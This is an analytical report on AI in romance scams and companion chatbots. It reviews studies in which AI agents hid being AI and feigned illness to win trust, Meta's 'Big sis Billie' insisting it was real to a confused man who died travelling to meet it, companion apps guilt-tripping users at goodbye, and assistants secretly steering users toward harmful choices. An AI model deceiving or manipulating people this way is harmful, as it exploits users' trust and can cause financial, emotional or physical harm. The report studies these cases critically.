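A romance scam can last for months, and for most of that time the scammer asks for nothing. In the version often called "pig butchering", the scammer builds a friendship or romance by text message and then steers the victim into a fake investment. The name compares victims to pigs fattened for slaughter, so Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) use the term "romance baiting" in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*. They interviewed 145 people who had worked in these operations, many of them victims of trafficking, and five people who had fallen for the scam.

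### How the scam works

The first contact often looks like a mistake. In one set of messages that victims gave to Gressel and colleagues, "Nicole" asks whether she has reached Mary. Other scammers use dating or social media profiles. They ask anyone who replies about their job, family and experience of investing, and drop people who seem poor, sceptical or slow to answer. They move the rest to an encrypted app, where the social media company can't see the conversation.

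The scammer then spends weeks or months building rapport, writing every day, asking whether the victim has had lunch, and sharing an invented past. One trafficked worker posed as a successful woman in her thirties in the beauty industry. The worker's bosses had chosen that industry because most men wouldn't ask about the details, and because the character would seem not to need anyone's money.

The new friend brings up investing gradually, mentioning having made money from cryptocurrency and offering to explain how. One victim refused for a long time. The scammer praised this caution, apologised for causing any discomfort, and suggested that the victim help manage the scammer's account instead. Then he began to talk about moving to the same city.

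Victims who agree then open an account on a trading website that the criminals control. One worker had heard that a copy of such a site costs a little over $200. The site shows impressive gains, and victims can often withdraw some real money at first, which makes the profits look genuine.

The scammer then presses for larger sums. When victims try to withdraw their money, the site demands invented fees or freezes the account, and this continues until they run out of money or give up. One victim wrote that they had deposited 80,000 USDT, a digital currency worth about a dollar a unit, but could not afford the last 40,000. The victim also wrote "hello?" because the scammer had stopped replying.

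### Which stages language models handle

Much of this work takes place in guarded compounds in Southeast Asia. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff worked on contact and rapport, and senior staff took over to get the money. From late 2024, Gressel and colleagues asked 34 insiders about AI, and all reported using ChatGPT in their daily work. They used it to translate messages, polish their tone and draft replies from the chat history. Fewer than 35% described attempts to automate more, such as generating opening messages or letting one worker hold several conversations at once. Nobody reported a model running the whole rapport stage by itself.

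Specialised software has since made this easier. *Deceptive by Design* (2026), a report by the security nonprofit C4ADS, examined two sets of tools used in scam compounds. One translates between more than 100 languages, while the other can send AI-generated replies and pass victims from one scammer to another. AP's *How global scammers in Myanmar use US tech to fleece people* (2026) describes how Safeer Mohammed Koorimannil, a trafficked worker, used such software to pose as a 28-year-old Singaporean woman called Ella. He had four days to make each victim fall in love, chatted with more than 100 people in a typical shift, and targeted some 50,000 in a month. AP also reports that OpenAI banned three accounts after journalists shared their findings.

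Language models write or translate many of the messages in the contact and rapport stages, but in scam compounds people still run the conversations and take the money. Some criminals seem to have automated more. According to KSL's *Artificial intelligence dating scams move beyond fake profiles to entire fake apps*, Anthropic found fake dating apps on which more than 4,700 AI personas had interacted with 25,000 people.

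### The four questions at each stage

| Stage | Was anything false? | Were there reasons to weigh? | What was hidden? | Would it survive disclosure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contact | The name and the "mistake" | Hardly any | Identity and aim | Almost certainly not |
| Rapport | The life story, but not the attention | None about money | Identity and aim | Perhaps, if people learned only that they were talking to an AI |
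| Investment story | The expertise and past profits | Yes, but invented | Who owns the site | No |
| Staged profit | The gains on the screen | Yes, including a real withdrawal | Who pays the withdrawal, and why | No |
| Loss | The fees and the frozen account | Few, and mostly pressure | That the money has gone | No |

The rapport stage is the hardest to classify. A message asking whether someone slept well contains no lie, and the recipient does get some attention. But that attention is not evidence about cryptocurrency, since a good listener may know nothing about investing. A victim who invests out of affection, or for fear of disappointing a friend, is being manipulated, much as Owen is when Marta sighs at him. The victim is also being deceived, because the friend is invented.

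The staged profit appeals much more directly to the victim's judgment. A careful person might well test an investment by putting in a small sum and withdrawing it, and the test succeeds because the criminals pay out the money. An expert quoted in Axios' *4 romance scams to watch out for this V-Day* (2026) says this kind of fraud is hard to detect because victims think they are investing legitimately. Like the employee at Arup, they are weighing forged evidence, so "deception" describes this stage better than "manipulation".

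A victim would presumably end the relationship with Nicole on learning that its purpose was to get their savings, but might not on learning only that Nicole is a chatbot, since users of companion apps grow attached to chatbots they know are chatbots.

### A week of texting with a human and a chatbot

Gressel and colleagues tested whether a chatbot could handle the rapport stage alone by having 22 volunteers text with two strangers on WhatsApp for seven days. The volunteers came mainly from university circles, believed the study was about how people form relationships online, and agreed to spend at least 15 minutes a day with each stranger. One stranger was a university staff member with six hours of training, and the other was an AI agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. Both followed agendas based on scammers' manuals but kept the conversation platonic.

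The researchers did not tell the volunteers that either partner was an AI, and they instructed the agent never to admit it. Its software broke up long messages, added typing mistakes and delayed replies by a few minutes. If a volunteer went quiet, it could restart the conversation. The researchers gave the AI's character a mild fever on the fourth day to win sympathy.

On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. About ten people (46%) did so for the AI and about four (18%) for the human. Greenberg (2026) reports in *AI Scammers Are Better at Building Trust Than Humans* that the volunteers' average trust was 3.78 out of 5 for the AI and 3.31 for the human. A gap that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. The AI's lead was clearest on emotional trust and feelings of connection, while its lead on reliability could have been chance.

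Only one volunteer realized during the week that a partner was an AI. Another became suspicious and asked, but was satisfied when the AI said it was typing between work projects. After the researchers revealed that one partner had been an AI, 20 of the 22 volunteers correctly identified which one. Gressel and colleagues attribute this mainly to hindsight.

The result on trust is fairly convincing for such a small experiment, but the result on compliance is weaker. If the two partners had been equally effective, a gap of six people would still have arisen by chance 3% to 18% of the time, depending on how many volunteers agreed to both requests. The requests also differed. The human recommended a puzzle game, while the AI asked people to try a productivity app that its character had supposedly helped a friend improve, a story it had introduced two days earlier. The researchers varied the requests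 to avoid suspicion, but some people may prefer helping a friend's project to playing a puzzle game.

The AI may also have won because it was available more of the time. It could reply within minutes all day, whereas the human partners exchanged messages as part of their jobs. Volunteers sent about 80% of their messages to the AI, according to Greenberg. They may have written to it more because they liked it, or they may have come to like it because it was always there.

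News coverage made the human side sound stronger than it was. Greenberg describes the human partner as an expert in romance scams, and Prada (2026) reported the result under the headline *AI Chatbots Are Better at Scamming People Than Human Scammers, Study Finds*. Gressel and colleagues say that real scammers, with months of practice, would probably do better than their university staff. But a worker handling a hundred conversations at once can't give each victim much attention, so an AI's greater availability might be a bigger advantage in a real scam compound.

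Installing a free app is also a much smaller step than handing over savings. Both partners had introduced themselves as part of the study team, so the volunteers had good reason to think the request was safe. Gressel and colleagues accept that their 46% figure doesn't predict how many people would lose money. Because the volunteers had agreed to chat every day, the experiment can't show how many strangers would have ignored the first message.

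### Whether a scam shows persuasive ability

One view is that romance scams are deception and provide no evidence about persuasion. The victim invests because they believe an invented person and an invented investment are real, and would refuse if they knew the truth. A successful scam shows only that the victim believed the lie. This view fits the narrow definition of persuasion, since nobody gives the victim a genuine reason to invest.

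The lies alone don't explain why people in the experiment trusted the AI more than the human partner. Both partners played similar characters, followed similar instructions and hid the same aim, and the AI also had to lie about being human. Something other than the false story must have made a difference, whether that was warmth, patience or simply being available. Listening attentively for days is a real social skill, even when a machine does it for a criminal, and one volunteer called the AI "a very good listener" and felt "heard and understood".

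Scam syndicates also act as though skill matters. They train their workers to provide "emotional value" and reserve the final stage for their most experienced staff. In *Fake it till you make it*, Asyalı and colleagues (2026) analysed scammers' training manuals and found systematic use of communication and relationship tactics to win trust and commitment. Syndicates would have little reason to teach these skills if a stolen photo and a false name were enough.

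On the opposite view, winning trust is a persuasive ability, and fraud is one use of it. A nurse or a salesperson who listens well can use the same ability honestly. *Synthetic Trust Attacks* (2026) discusses the experiment under the heading "LLM persuasion" and calls it direct evidence that AI already outperforms human operators. Linch's broad definition of persuasion would also include winning trust.

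But this ability differs from the one the political experiments measured. The AI that beat champion debaters wrote long replies full of factual claims. The scam agent had instructions to write messages of 10 to 30 words and to take a deep interest in the other person's life. A model could be excellent at one and mediocre at the other, so calling both "persuasion" can lead people to treat evidence of one as evidence of the other.

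It is also unclear how much the volunteers would have trusted an AI that was honest with them. The exit survey asked whether knowing that their partner was an AI would have changed their responses, but the paper gives no figures for the answers. A better test would repeat the week-long experiment with a third partner, an AI that said it was one and announced on the first day that it would ask for a favour. If nearly half the volunteers still installed the app, the attention they received would explain most of the effect, but if hardly any did, the false identity would explain most of it.

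On present evidence, the first view is right that these scams are not persuasion in the narrow sense, but wrong that we can learn nothing about ability from them. The experiment provides some evidence that a chatbot can build rapport, which is a form of influence. Real scammers' profits are much weaker evidence of any skill, because they also depend on whom the scammers choose and what each conversation costs.

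### Why scammers send implausible messages

Many scam emails promise a fortune from Nigeria, even though the country is widely associated with such scams. Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research offered an explanation in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (2012). Sending the first email costs almost nothing, but every reply leads to a conversation that takes time. A scammer loses money on people who chat for a while and then realise it's a scam. An absurd email puts most of these people off, so those who answer are unusually likely to pay.

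A slightly adapted version of Herley's model gives the scammer's profit:

*Profit = N·d·t·G − N·(d·t + (1 − d)·f)·C*

Here *N* is the number of people contacted and *d* the share who could be defrauded. The scammer pursues a share *t* of those people and, by mistake, a share *f* of everyone else. Each victim yields *G*, and each person pursued costs *C*. (Herley defines *G* as the gain after costs, whereas this version subtracts the cost separately.)

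Suppose a scammer contacts a million people, 100 of whom could be defrauded. The scammer pursues 50 of those 100 and takes $2,000 from each, for a total of $100,000. The scammer also pursues 1% of everyone else, or 9,999 people, and gets nothing from them. If it costs $20 to pursue each person, the 10,049 conversations cost $200,980, and the scam loses about $101,000. If a chatbot reduces the cost to $1 per person, the scam earns about $90,000.

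Nobody in this example has become better at deceiving people. There are still 50 victims, and each loses the same amount. Changing the other numbers shows how much skill or selection would have to improve to have a similar effect.

| Scenario | Victims | People pursued | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 per person | 50 | 10,049 | −$101,000 |
| $1 per person | 50 | 10,049 | +$90,000 |
| $20 per person, twice as many people can be defrauded | 100 | 10,098 | −$2,000 |
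| $20 per person, implausible first message | 25 | 1,025 | +$29,500 |
| $1 per person, implausible first message | 25 | 1,025 | +$49,000 |

A more convincing scammer would increase the share of people who can be defrauded. At $20 per person, even doubling that share would not quite cover the costs. The last two rows assume that an implausible message puts off half of the possible victims but nine tenths of the people who would have wasted the scammer's time. At $20, the implausible message turns a loss into a profit. At $1, the scammer earns more with the plausible message, because wasted conversations cost little. Cheap chatbots could therefore lead scammers to pursue more sceptical people, whom they would once have tried to avoid.

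Romance scammers already filter people in another way, by asking early questions about work and savings so they can drop unpromising targets before spending weeks on them. The wrong-number text that comes first is believable, so it doesn't put off sceptics. In *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* (2014), Herley argues that criminals who target internet users need either costs that scale or an efficient way to find viable targets. Language models could help with both, since they can hold the long conversations and ask the early questions.

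### How much cheaper the conversations are

Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that trafficked workers still cost less than access to commercial models. Compounds pay these workers little or nothing, and sometimes demand a ransom for their release. More recent evidence suggests this may be changing. In *Cheap Date?*, Francis, Bright and Gallacher (2026) ran romance scams in a simulated online environment and found that moderately sized open models, which anyone can download, cut the cost by more than 90% compared with human labour in scam centres. In the worked example, a 90% cut would reduce the cost from $20 to $2 and turn the loss into a profit of about $80,000.

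The most capable models may not be the most useful to criminals. Francis and colleagues found that leading models' safeguards held up against romance scams, while very small models weren't capable enough to run them. Anthropic told Greenberg that Claude Opus 5 had responded appropriately in 97% of simulated romance-scam conversations. Gressel's team replied that this figure probably covers conversations that include the request for money. The weeks of friendly chat before the request contain much less for a model to refuse, and a human can take over before asking for money.

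Safeguards also seem weaker against smaller frauds. *I Do Intend to Deliver* (2026) had ten commercially hosted models play a seller who offers a free item and asks the buyer to pay for delivery in advance. The buyer paid in 61% of 1,200 conversations. In 472 conversations, the seller model identified the scenario as a scam in its reasoning or messages, but the buyer kept their money in only 339 of these. The experiment shows how the seller models behaved, but because the buyers were also language models, it doesn't show how many people would have fallen for the scam.

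Cheaper conversation should also make the most difference to small frauds. Victims of romance baiting often lose tens of thousands of dollars, and at $20,000 per victim the scam in the example would earn about $800,000 even if each conversation cost $20. Compounds can therefore make large profits with human labour, and cheaper chat would only increase them. A fraud that takes a few hundred dollars from each victim may be worth running only if a chatbot handles the conversations.

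Automation would also let people run romance scams without a compound. Erin West, a former prosecutor who now leads an anti-scam organisation, told Greenberg that investigators learn about the industry mainly through the compounds. With chatbots, she said, criminals could do the same work in "somebody's two-bedroom apartment".

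## Companion chatbots that claim to be real or press users to stay

In a romance scam, someone lies to get the victim's savings. Companion chatbots, offered as friends or partners, can tell users similar things without anyone having planned the lie. Their makers mostly earn money from subscriptions, advertising and in-app purchases, so they profit when users keep talking.

### "Big sis Billie"

In March 2025, Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old retired chef in New Jersey, packed a suitcase to visit "Big sis Billie", a Meta chatbot he had met on Facebook Messenger and believed was a woman in New York. Hurrying to catch a train in the dark, he fell, injured his head and neck, and died three days later. Horwitz (2025) reconstructed the events for Reuters in *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York*, using the chat transcript and the family's account.

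Bue, as his friends called him, had a stroke in 2017 and had recently got lost in his own neighbourhood. His whole exchange with the chatbot, Billie, is about a thousand words long. It began when he typed the letter "T", apparently by accident. He addressed Billie as his sister and mentioned that he had had a stroke and was confused. The chatbot flirted with him and soon said it had feelings "beyond just sisterly love". Bue suggested that they meet before going any further. The chatbot offered to visit him that weekend, and he offered to visit it instead.

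He asked repeatedly whether Billie was real, and the chatbot replied, "I'm REAL and I'm sitting here blushing because of YOU!" When he asked where it lived, it gave him an address, 123 Main Street, Apartment 404, and a door code, BILLIE4U, and asked whether to expect a kiss.

The screen did identify Billie as an AI. A notice at the top of the chat read "Messages are generated by AI. Some may be inaccurate or inappropriate", but the chatbot's first few messages pushed it out of view. The letters "AI" appeared in small type under Billie's name. The profile picture had a blue tick next to it, which Meta uses to show that a profile is authentic.

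Meta declined to comment on the death or explain why it lets chatbots tell users they are real people. It said only that Billie "is not Kendall Jenner", the celebrity whose likeness an earlier version had used. Meta's 200-plus pages of internal chatbot rules did not restrict the bots from claiming to be real or proposing to meet users. After Reuters asked about the rules, Meta removed passages that allowed romantic role play with children. It kept those that allowed false information and romantic role play with adults. Four months after Bue's death, Billie and other Meta characters were still flirting with users, often suggesting meeting and insisting that they were real.

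Bue's reason for travelling depended on a false belief. The label doesn't settle whether the invitation would pass the disclosure test, because he hadn't taken it in. His repeated questions suggest that he had doubts and cared about the answer. His daughter thinks he would probably have stopped believing in the woman if the chatbot hadn't said it was real. His family spent the day trying to keep him at home because they feared he would be robbed. They discovered the chatbot only after his fall, so they never had the chance to tell him what Billie was.

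New York now requires companion chatbots to disclose that they are not human at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours. Billie's chat with Bue already began with a notice, and a second one might not have outweighed the chatbot's direct answer to his question. Bue's confusion makes his case a poor guide to how often such an invitation would work on other people.

### Deception without a deceiver

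On the traditional view, deceiving someone requires an intention to mislead, which is hard to find in this case. Nothing in Horwitz's report suggests that a Meta employee wanted Bue to travel to an invented address, and whether language models have intentions is controversial. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) lists several substitutes for the system's own intention: the designers' intention, the product's purpose, the user's intention, or the foreseeable effects, as in negligence law.

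Foreseeability fits this case best. A company that writes detailed rules for flirtatious chatbots, and lets them claim to be human, can foresee that some users will believe them. That is a reason to hold Meta responsible, but it doesn't show that anyone deceived Bue in the traditional sense, because failing to prevent a foreseeable mistake is not the same as intending it.

Tarsney (2024), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, proposes dropping intention altogether. An AI system that can talk people into buying a harmful product is dangerous whatever is going on inside it, so Tarsney defines deception and manipulation by their effects. The standard of comparison is what a person would think under "semi-ideal" conditions. These require that she has been shown all the relevant information available to humanity and has had enough time to think, given how difficult the question is.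 The definitions are then:

- A statement is *deceptive* about a question if it tends to move the person's beliefs further from those she would endorse under semi-ideal conditions.
- A statement is *manipulative* about a choice if it tends to move her behaviour further from what she would endorse under semi-ideal conditions.

A person "endorses" a belief or choice here if she judges it appropriate for her actual situation. The conditions are only semi-ideal because Tarsney does not assume that she reasons well or draws the right conclusions. Researchers could therefore put people in roughly these conditions and see what they decide, instead of deciding for them what is rational or good.

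For a yes-or-no question, let *p* be the probability a person gives to "yes" beforehand, *r* the probability she gives after hearing the statement, and *q* the probability she would endorse under semi-ideal conditions. The statement is deceptive if it tends to make

*|r − q| > |p − q|*

Suppose Bue thought it 60% likely that Billie was a real woman, but would have lowered this to 2% if someone had shown him how Meta made the chatbot and given him a day to think. If "I'm REAL" raised his estimate to 95%, it was deceptive because it moved him from 58 to 93 points away from his informed view. The invitation was manipulative if he would have stayed at home without it and, once informed, would have preferred to stay. The question about a kiss stated nothing false, but it was also manipulative if it made him more likely to go. These judgments don't depend on anyone's intention.

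Tarsney's definition may give confused people the least protection. Someone in Bue's condition might see all the evidence, think about it for a week and still believe that Billie is real. The chatbot's claim would then not count as deceptive, because it would not have moved him away from his informed view. Tarsney could answer that a statement is deceptive if it tends to move people away from their informed views, but that works better for an advertisement seen by millions than for a private message to one man.

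The definition also leaves out how the influence worked. When Irving uses a manipulative tactic to stop Tonya returning to an abusive partner, she ends up doing what she would endorse on reflection, so by Tarsney's definition he has not manipulated her. By the same definition, a chatbot that makes an honest mistake about the date of a battle has deceived anyone who believes it. Counting honest mistakes may be acceptable for Tarsney's purpose, which is to set a stricter standard for AI than we apply to people. But the definition still cannot distinguish a guilt trip from a good argument when both lead to the same choice.

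Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, pay more attention to the process. They identify four marks of manipulation by AI:

- *Incentives*: influencing people would earn the system more reward in training.
- *Intent*: the system can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour serves some objective. This implies nothing about whether it is conscious.
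- *Covertness*: people are unaware of how the system is trying to change them.
- *Harm*: the influence leaves people worse off, for example compared with what would have happened without it.

In Bue's case, covertness and harm are fairly clear. Current and former employees told Horwitz that Meta's rules reflected an emphasis on engagement, but this doesn't show that training rewarded chatbots for claiming to be real. Intent is the hardest to establish. The reporter's later chats suggest that the behaviour was a regular pattern, but a model could have learned it by imitating romantic fiction.

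Carroll and colleagues warn that a definition without intent may cover too much. A system that acts at random might once do something covert and harmful, and calling that manipulation would seem odd. Tarsney objects that even treating a system "as if" it had intentions brings back most of the difficulty, because its behaviour may push people in a consistent direction without fitting any coherent aim. A practical advantage of Tarsney's approach is that we can assess Billie's claim that it is real without first settling what the model was trying to do.

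### What companion apps reply to "goodbye"

Researchers also disagree about whether manipulation has to be covert. Carroll and colleagues think it probably does. In their view, an influence that people know about is persuasion if they accept it and coercion if they don't. Tarsney thinks people can be manipulated even when they know it is happening.

Companion apps are a test case for telling persuasion apart from manipulation, because some reply to a goodbye by making the user feel bad about leaving. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, collected 200 replies to goodbyes from each of six popular apps. GPT-4o played the user, exchanging four pairs of messages with the companion before sending a goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now". Two of the researchers then classified each reply.

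They judged 37.4% of the replies from five of the apps to be manipulative, with shares ranging from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on wellbeing, produced none, and including it lowers the overall share to 31%.

These figures don't show how often real users face unwelcome pressure. On three of the apps, the researchers talked to popular characters chosen at random, and some users may pick a possessive character because they enjoy the drama. The conversations were also very short, though this means the apps produced such replies without a long relationship to draw on.

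To measure the effect, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 American adults talk to a chatbot called Jessie for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Jessie answered either neutrally or with one of five tactics taken from the apps. Participants could leave at once or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read either a neutral reply or one that used a tactic, and rated how likely they would be to stop using such an app.

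| Reply to the goodbye | Share of manipulative replies in the apps | Average time stayed (seconds) | Messages sent | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 34% | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
| "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21% | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |
| "You're just going to leave?" | 20% | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 16% | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
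| Grabbing the user's arm, in role play | 13% | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |

The remaining tactic, ignoring the goodbye, made up 3% of the manipulative replies, and the experiments left it out. (The shares add up to more than 100% because some replies used more than one tactic.)

All five tactics kept people chatting longer. The paper's headline increase of "up to 14×" refers to the number of messages, from a baseline of about one for every four people. The most effective tactic kept people for 82 more seconds. Some of that effect may have had little to do with manipulation, because the neutral reply closed the conversation by wishing people a peaceful day, while the others invited an answer. A harmless question such as "Same time tomorrow?" might also have kept people for a while.

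People's ratings suggested that curiosity kept them talking after "one more thing", while anger helped explain why they answered the other tactics. Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained the effect. The researchers read 250 conversations in which people had replied to one of the tactics. In about 75% of these, people repeated that they were leaving, and in 43% they were polite about it. One participant answered a pleading message from Jessie with the reassurance "You have been more than enough", while another participant asked, "Are you threatening me?"

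These participants knew they were talking to an AI, and some of the replies contained no false statement. "You're just going to leave?" is a question and gives no reason to stay, yet it kept people an extra 39 seconds on average. That looks like manipulation without deception. Other replies combine the two. "I need you" is false unless the program has needs, and "one more thing" is deceptive if the chatbot has nothing to add.

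People who answered politely before leaving gave up time they had meant to spend elsewhere because the chatbot exploited their habit of courtesy. The influence on many of them was certainly slight, and one could object that it didn't subvert their judgment. But it would be odd to say that someone who lingered after a guilt trip had been persuaded or coerced. Since these users could see what the chatbot was doing, the results count against the view that manipulation must be covert.

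The promise of "one more thing" was the most effective tactic, yet neither it nor "You're leaving already?" clearly increased people's intention to quit or their inclination to criticise the app publicly. Readers rated the promise as more manipulative than a neutral reply, but they apparently didn't mind much. Companies therefore can't rely on complaints to judge whether they are overusing it. In another experiment with 1,160 people, the promise worked equally well after five or 15 minutes of conversation, so it doesn't seem to need an established bond. Guilt might need such a bond, and a single chat with a stranger is a weak test of that effect.

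De Freitas and colleagues don't know whether developers wrote instructions for these replies, trained models to keep users engaged, or got the behaviour by accident. Flourish produced no such replies, which shows that a companion app can operate without them but doesn't explain why the other apps produce them.

### Assistants with a hidden aim

With goodbye messages, only a minute or so is at stake. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when an assistant secretly works against the user on a larger decision. The intention was clear because the researchers supplied it. The 233 participants considered either purchases, such as a fitness tracker, or emotional problems, such as a conflict with a close friend. Each of three scenarios offered one good option and three harmful ones. The harmful purchases included one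 that exceeded the user's budget and one with a low price but costly subscription fees.

Participants rated the options, talked to an assistant for at least ten turns, and rated the options again. All the assistants ran on GPT-4o and knew the participant's personality traits. The researchers randomly assigned people to one of three versions:

- The *neutral* assistant had instructions to help the user.
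- The *manipulative* assistant had instructions to steer the user towards one particular harmful option. Its instructions promised 100 points for success, 50 for another harmful option and none for the good one.
- The *strategy-enhanced* assistant had the same hidden aim and a list of psychological tactics.

| Assistant | Purchases: switched to a harmful option | Purchases: switched to the best option | Emotional problems: switched to a harmful option | Emotional problems: switched to the best option |
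|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 28.3% | 31.7% | 12.8% | 28.2% |
| Manipulative | 61.4% | 5.3% | 42.3% | 11.7% |
| Strategy-enhanced | 59.6% | 4.4% | 41.5% | 13.0% |

The paper's abstract gives different figures for harmful purchases, 35.8% with the neutral assistant and 62.3% with the manipulative one. That would make the gap about 27 percentage points instead of 33, which is still large. The list of tactics made no clear difference to how often people switched, but the trial had only about 40 people in each group and could have missed a modest effect.

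Sabour and colleagues call all of this manipulation, but much of it was deception by this report's definitions, because the assistants posed as helpers while working against the user. They did this with few lies about the options themselves. The strategy-enhanced assistant fabricated information in only 3.9% of its replies about purchases and 1.9% of those about emotional problems, but tried to make the user feel good in 30% and 46%, respectively.

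Most people found the manipulative assistants helpful. In the purchase scenarios, 13% of those with the manipulative assistant and 29% of those with the strategy-enhanced one mentioned signs of a hidden motive without being asked. Few people did so in the emotional scenarios.

The trial lacked a disclosure test. After it ended, the researchers told participants what the assistants had been doing and which options were best, but they don't report asking them to choose again. The new choices would have shown whether the advice still worked once people knew its aim, and would have approximated what people would choose under Tarsney's semi-ideal conditions. Instead, the researchers decided which options were harmful. That seems fair for a subscription the user can't afford, but is more debatable for emotional problems, where one "harmful" option was venting without trying to solve the problem.

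No one spent any money, and the needs and budgets belonged to an imaginary user. People may change their minds more easily about a fitness tracker they will never own. The trial therefore shows that a hidden aim can make a seemingly helpful assistant harmful, but not how much money real customers would lose.

### What EU law forbids

The European Union's AI Act bans some manipulative and deceptive AI, and the ban has applied since 2 February 2025, according to the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*. Article 5(1)(a) sets four conditions, all of which must hold:

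1. Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system deploys subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques aim to distort people's behaviour materially, or have that effect. They must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, and lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made.
4. The distorted behaviour causes significant harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to.

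Companies that break the ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, which are not binding, apply the ban even when nobody intended the manipulation, although the word "purposefully" suggests that somebody must. The ban then covers systems that learn manipulative techniques from their training data or learn to game human feedback. It doesn't apply if the manipulation is incidental and the provider has taken suitable precautions. It does cover techniques that people notice but can't resist. The guidelines are therefore close to Tarsney's position on both intention and covertness, though they add a requirement of significant harm.

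The guidelines also exempt "lawful persuasion". According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), an AI system may appeal to emotions as well as reason if it explains its objectives and how it works. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* adds that the information must be accurate. The exemption is broader than persuasion in the narrow sense, because an honest appeal to emotion need not give a reason that bears on the choice. It depends on whether the system disclosed its aim, whereas the disclosure test depends on whether the influence would have worked if people had known the aim.

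Any companion app on sale in the EU easily meets the first condition, and many of the goodbye messages probably meet the second. "Please don't leave, I need you!" would be hard to defend as lawful persuasion because it doesn't disclose that the company earns more when people stay. A provider would also struggle to call manipulation incidental if it appeared in more than half of an app's replies to a goodbye.

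The third condition is more doubtful. The Commission requires a substantial effect on behaviour, and the experiment found average delays of under a minute and a half. Most of the people who replied repeated that they were leaving, which suggests that their ability to decide was largely intact.

The main obstacle is showing significant harm. If the most effective message delayed someone by 82 seconds every day and never lost its effect, they would lose about eight hours a year. *Manipulation and the AI Act* counts staying on a platform unwillingly as a harm that can add up to years of lost time, but eight hours a year is hardly significant by itself. A stronger case would involve emotional dependence. The Commission gives the example of a companion app that makes users dependent and encourages addiction-like behaviour, potentially leading to suicidal behaviour. It also says that regulators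 should consider cumulative effects and how vulnerable the users are.

A single goodbye message is therefore almost certainly lawful under this ban, but an app that used such messages every night on a dependent user might not be. *Risks and Rights in Artificial Companionship* (2026), a report with the European consumers' organisation BEUC, finds that the ban does little about companion apps because its definitions are vague and its harm threshold often excludes psychological harm. The guidelines do include psychological harm, but a regulator would still have to show that the messages contributed to the dependence, and the user may have been lonely to begin with. The best evidence would come from switching these messages off for a random half of an app's users and following both groups for several months.

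If a case like Bue's arose in the EU, it would raise the opposite difficulty. The harm would be beyond dispute, and a chatbot that insists it is a real woman is presenting false information. The labels on the screen would count in the company's favour, although under the guidelines people can be deceived despite such notices. The argument would probably be about whether the company could reasonably have foreseen that a false invitation would lead to a fatal fall on the way to the train.

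## Eight weeks of hidden persuasion, and influence outside the laboratory

Sabour and colleagues tested secretly hostile assistants that had a person's full attention for one conversation about one decision. A company that wanted to change its users' politics through an ordinary chatbot would have to do so in conversations about whatever they happened to ask. This can go badly, as it did in May 2025, when xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla tested a subtler version in the field experiment mentioned earlier.

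### A chatbot with a hidden opinion

Researchers built a chatbot with web search, a voice mode and most other features of commercial products, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. Participants spent four weeks getting used to it. The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups for eight weeks, and paid them $4 for each week they held at least ten conversations.

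- The *control group* (1,106 people) used the unmodified chatbot.
- The *covert group* (1,422) used a chatbot with secret instructions to argue against their existing view on universal basic income (UBI), a regular payment to everyone with no conditions attached.
- The *single-conversation group* (632) used the unmodified chatbot, then had one conversation at the end with a survey chatbot that openly argued against their view on UBI.

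The researchers chose UBI because few Americans have firm opinions about it and because it is easy to connect to everyday subjects. The covert chatbot had instructions to watch for talk of jobs, money, taxes or automation and then add a sentence or two for or against UBI, at most once per conversation. If no natural opening arose, it was not to mention UBI.

UBI came up less often than the researchers had expected. Each person in the covert group had about 65 conversations over the eight weeks, and the subject came up in 3.4% of them, or about two. After five weeks, only a third of the group had encountered it. The researchers then added an economics news story and suggested economic topics to everyone's home page. Even so, 40% of the covert group never saw UBI mentioned.

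| Movement towards the chatbot's side | Covert chatbot, eight weeks | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Points on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Yes-or-no vote on $1,500 a month (pp) | 1 | 21 |

A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers are spread. If opinions follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.36 standard deviations moves someone from the middle of the group past about 14% of the others, while an effect of 0.034 moves them past about 1%. The covert effect barely passed the researchers' preregistered test, which checked only for movement in the intended direction, and the 1-point change in the imaginary vote could easily be chance. Weekly surveys detected no effect at any point and no sign of one building up.

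### Sound arguments from a partial adviser

Users knew they were talking to an AI, and what it told them about UBI may well have been true. A remark that regular payments would help people who lose their jobs to automation is a reason someone can weigh and reject. So on the questions about falsehood and reasons, the covert chatbot looks much more like Marta explaining about the freezer than like a romance scammer.

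But the chatbot hid its aim, which was to oppose whatever the user already thought. Its remark seemed to come up because it was relevant, yet a supporter and an opponent of UBI who asked the same question about automation could have received opposite advice. People don't expect this of a general assistant, so the chatbot was posing as an impartial adviser. By the definitions used here, that is deception about the speaker's role, even if every argument was sound. It is a mild case because the consent form warned participants that they might encounter persuasive information.

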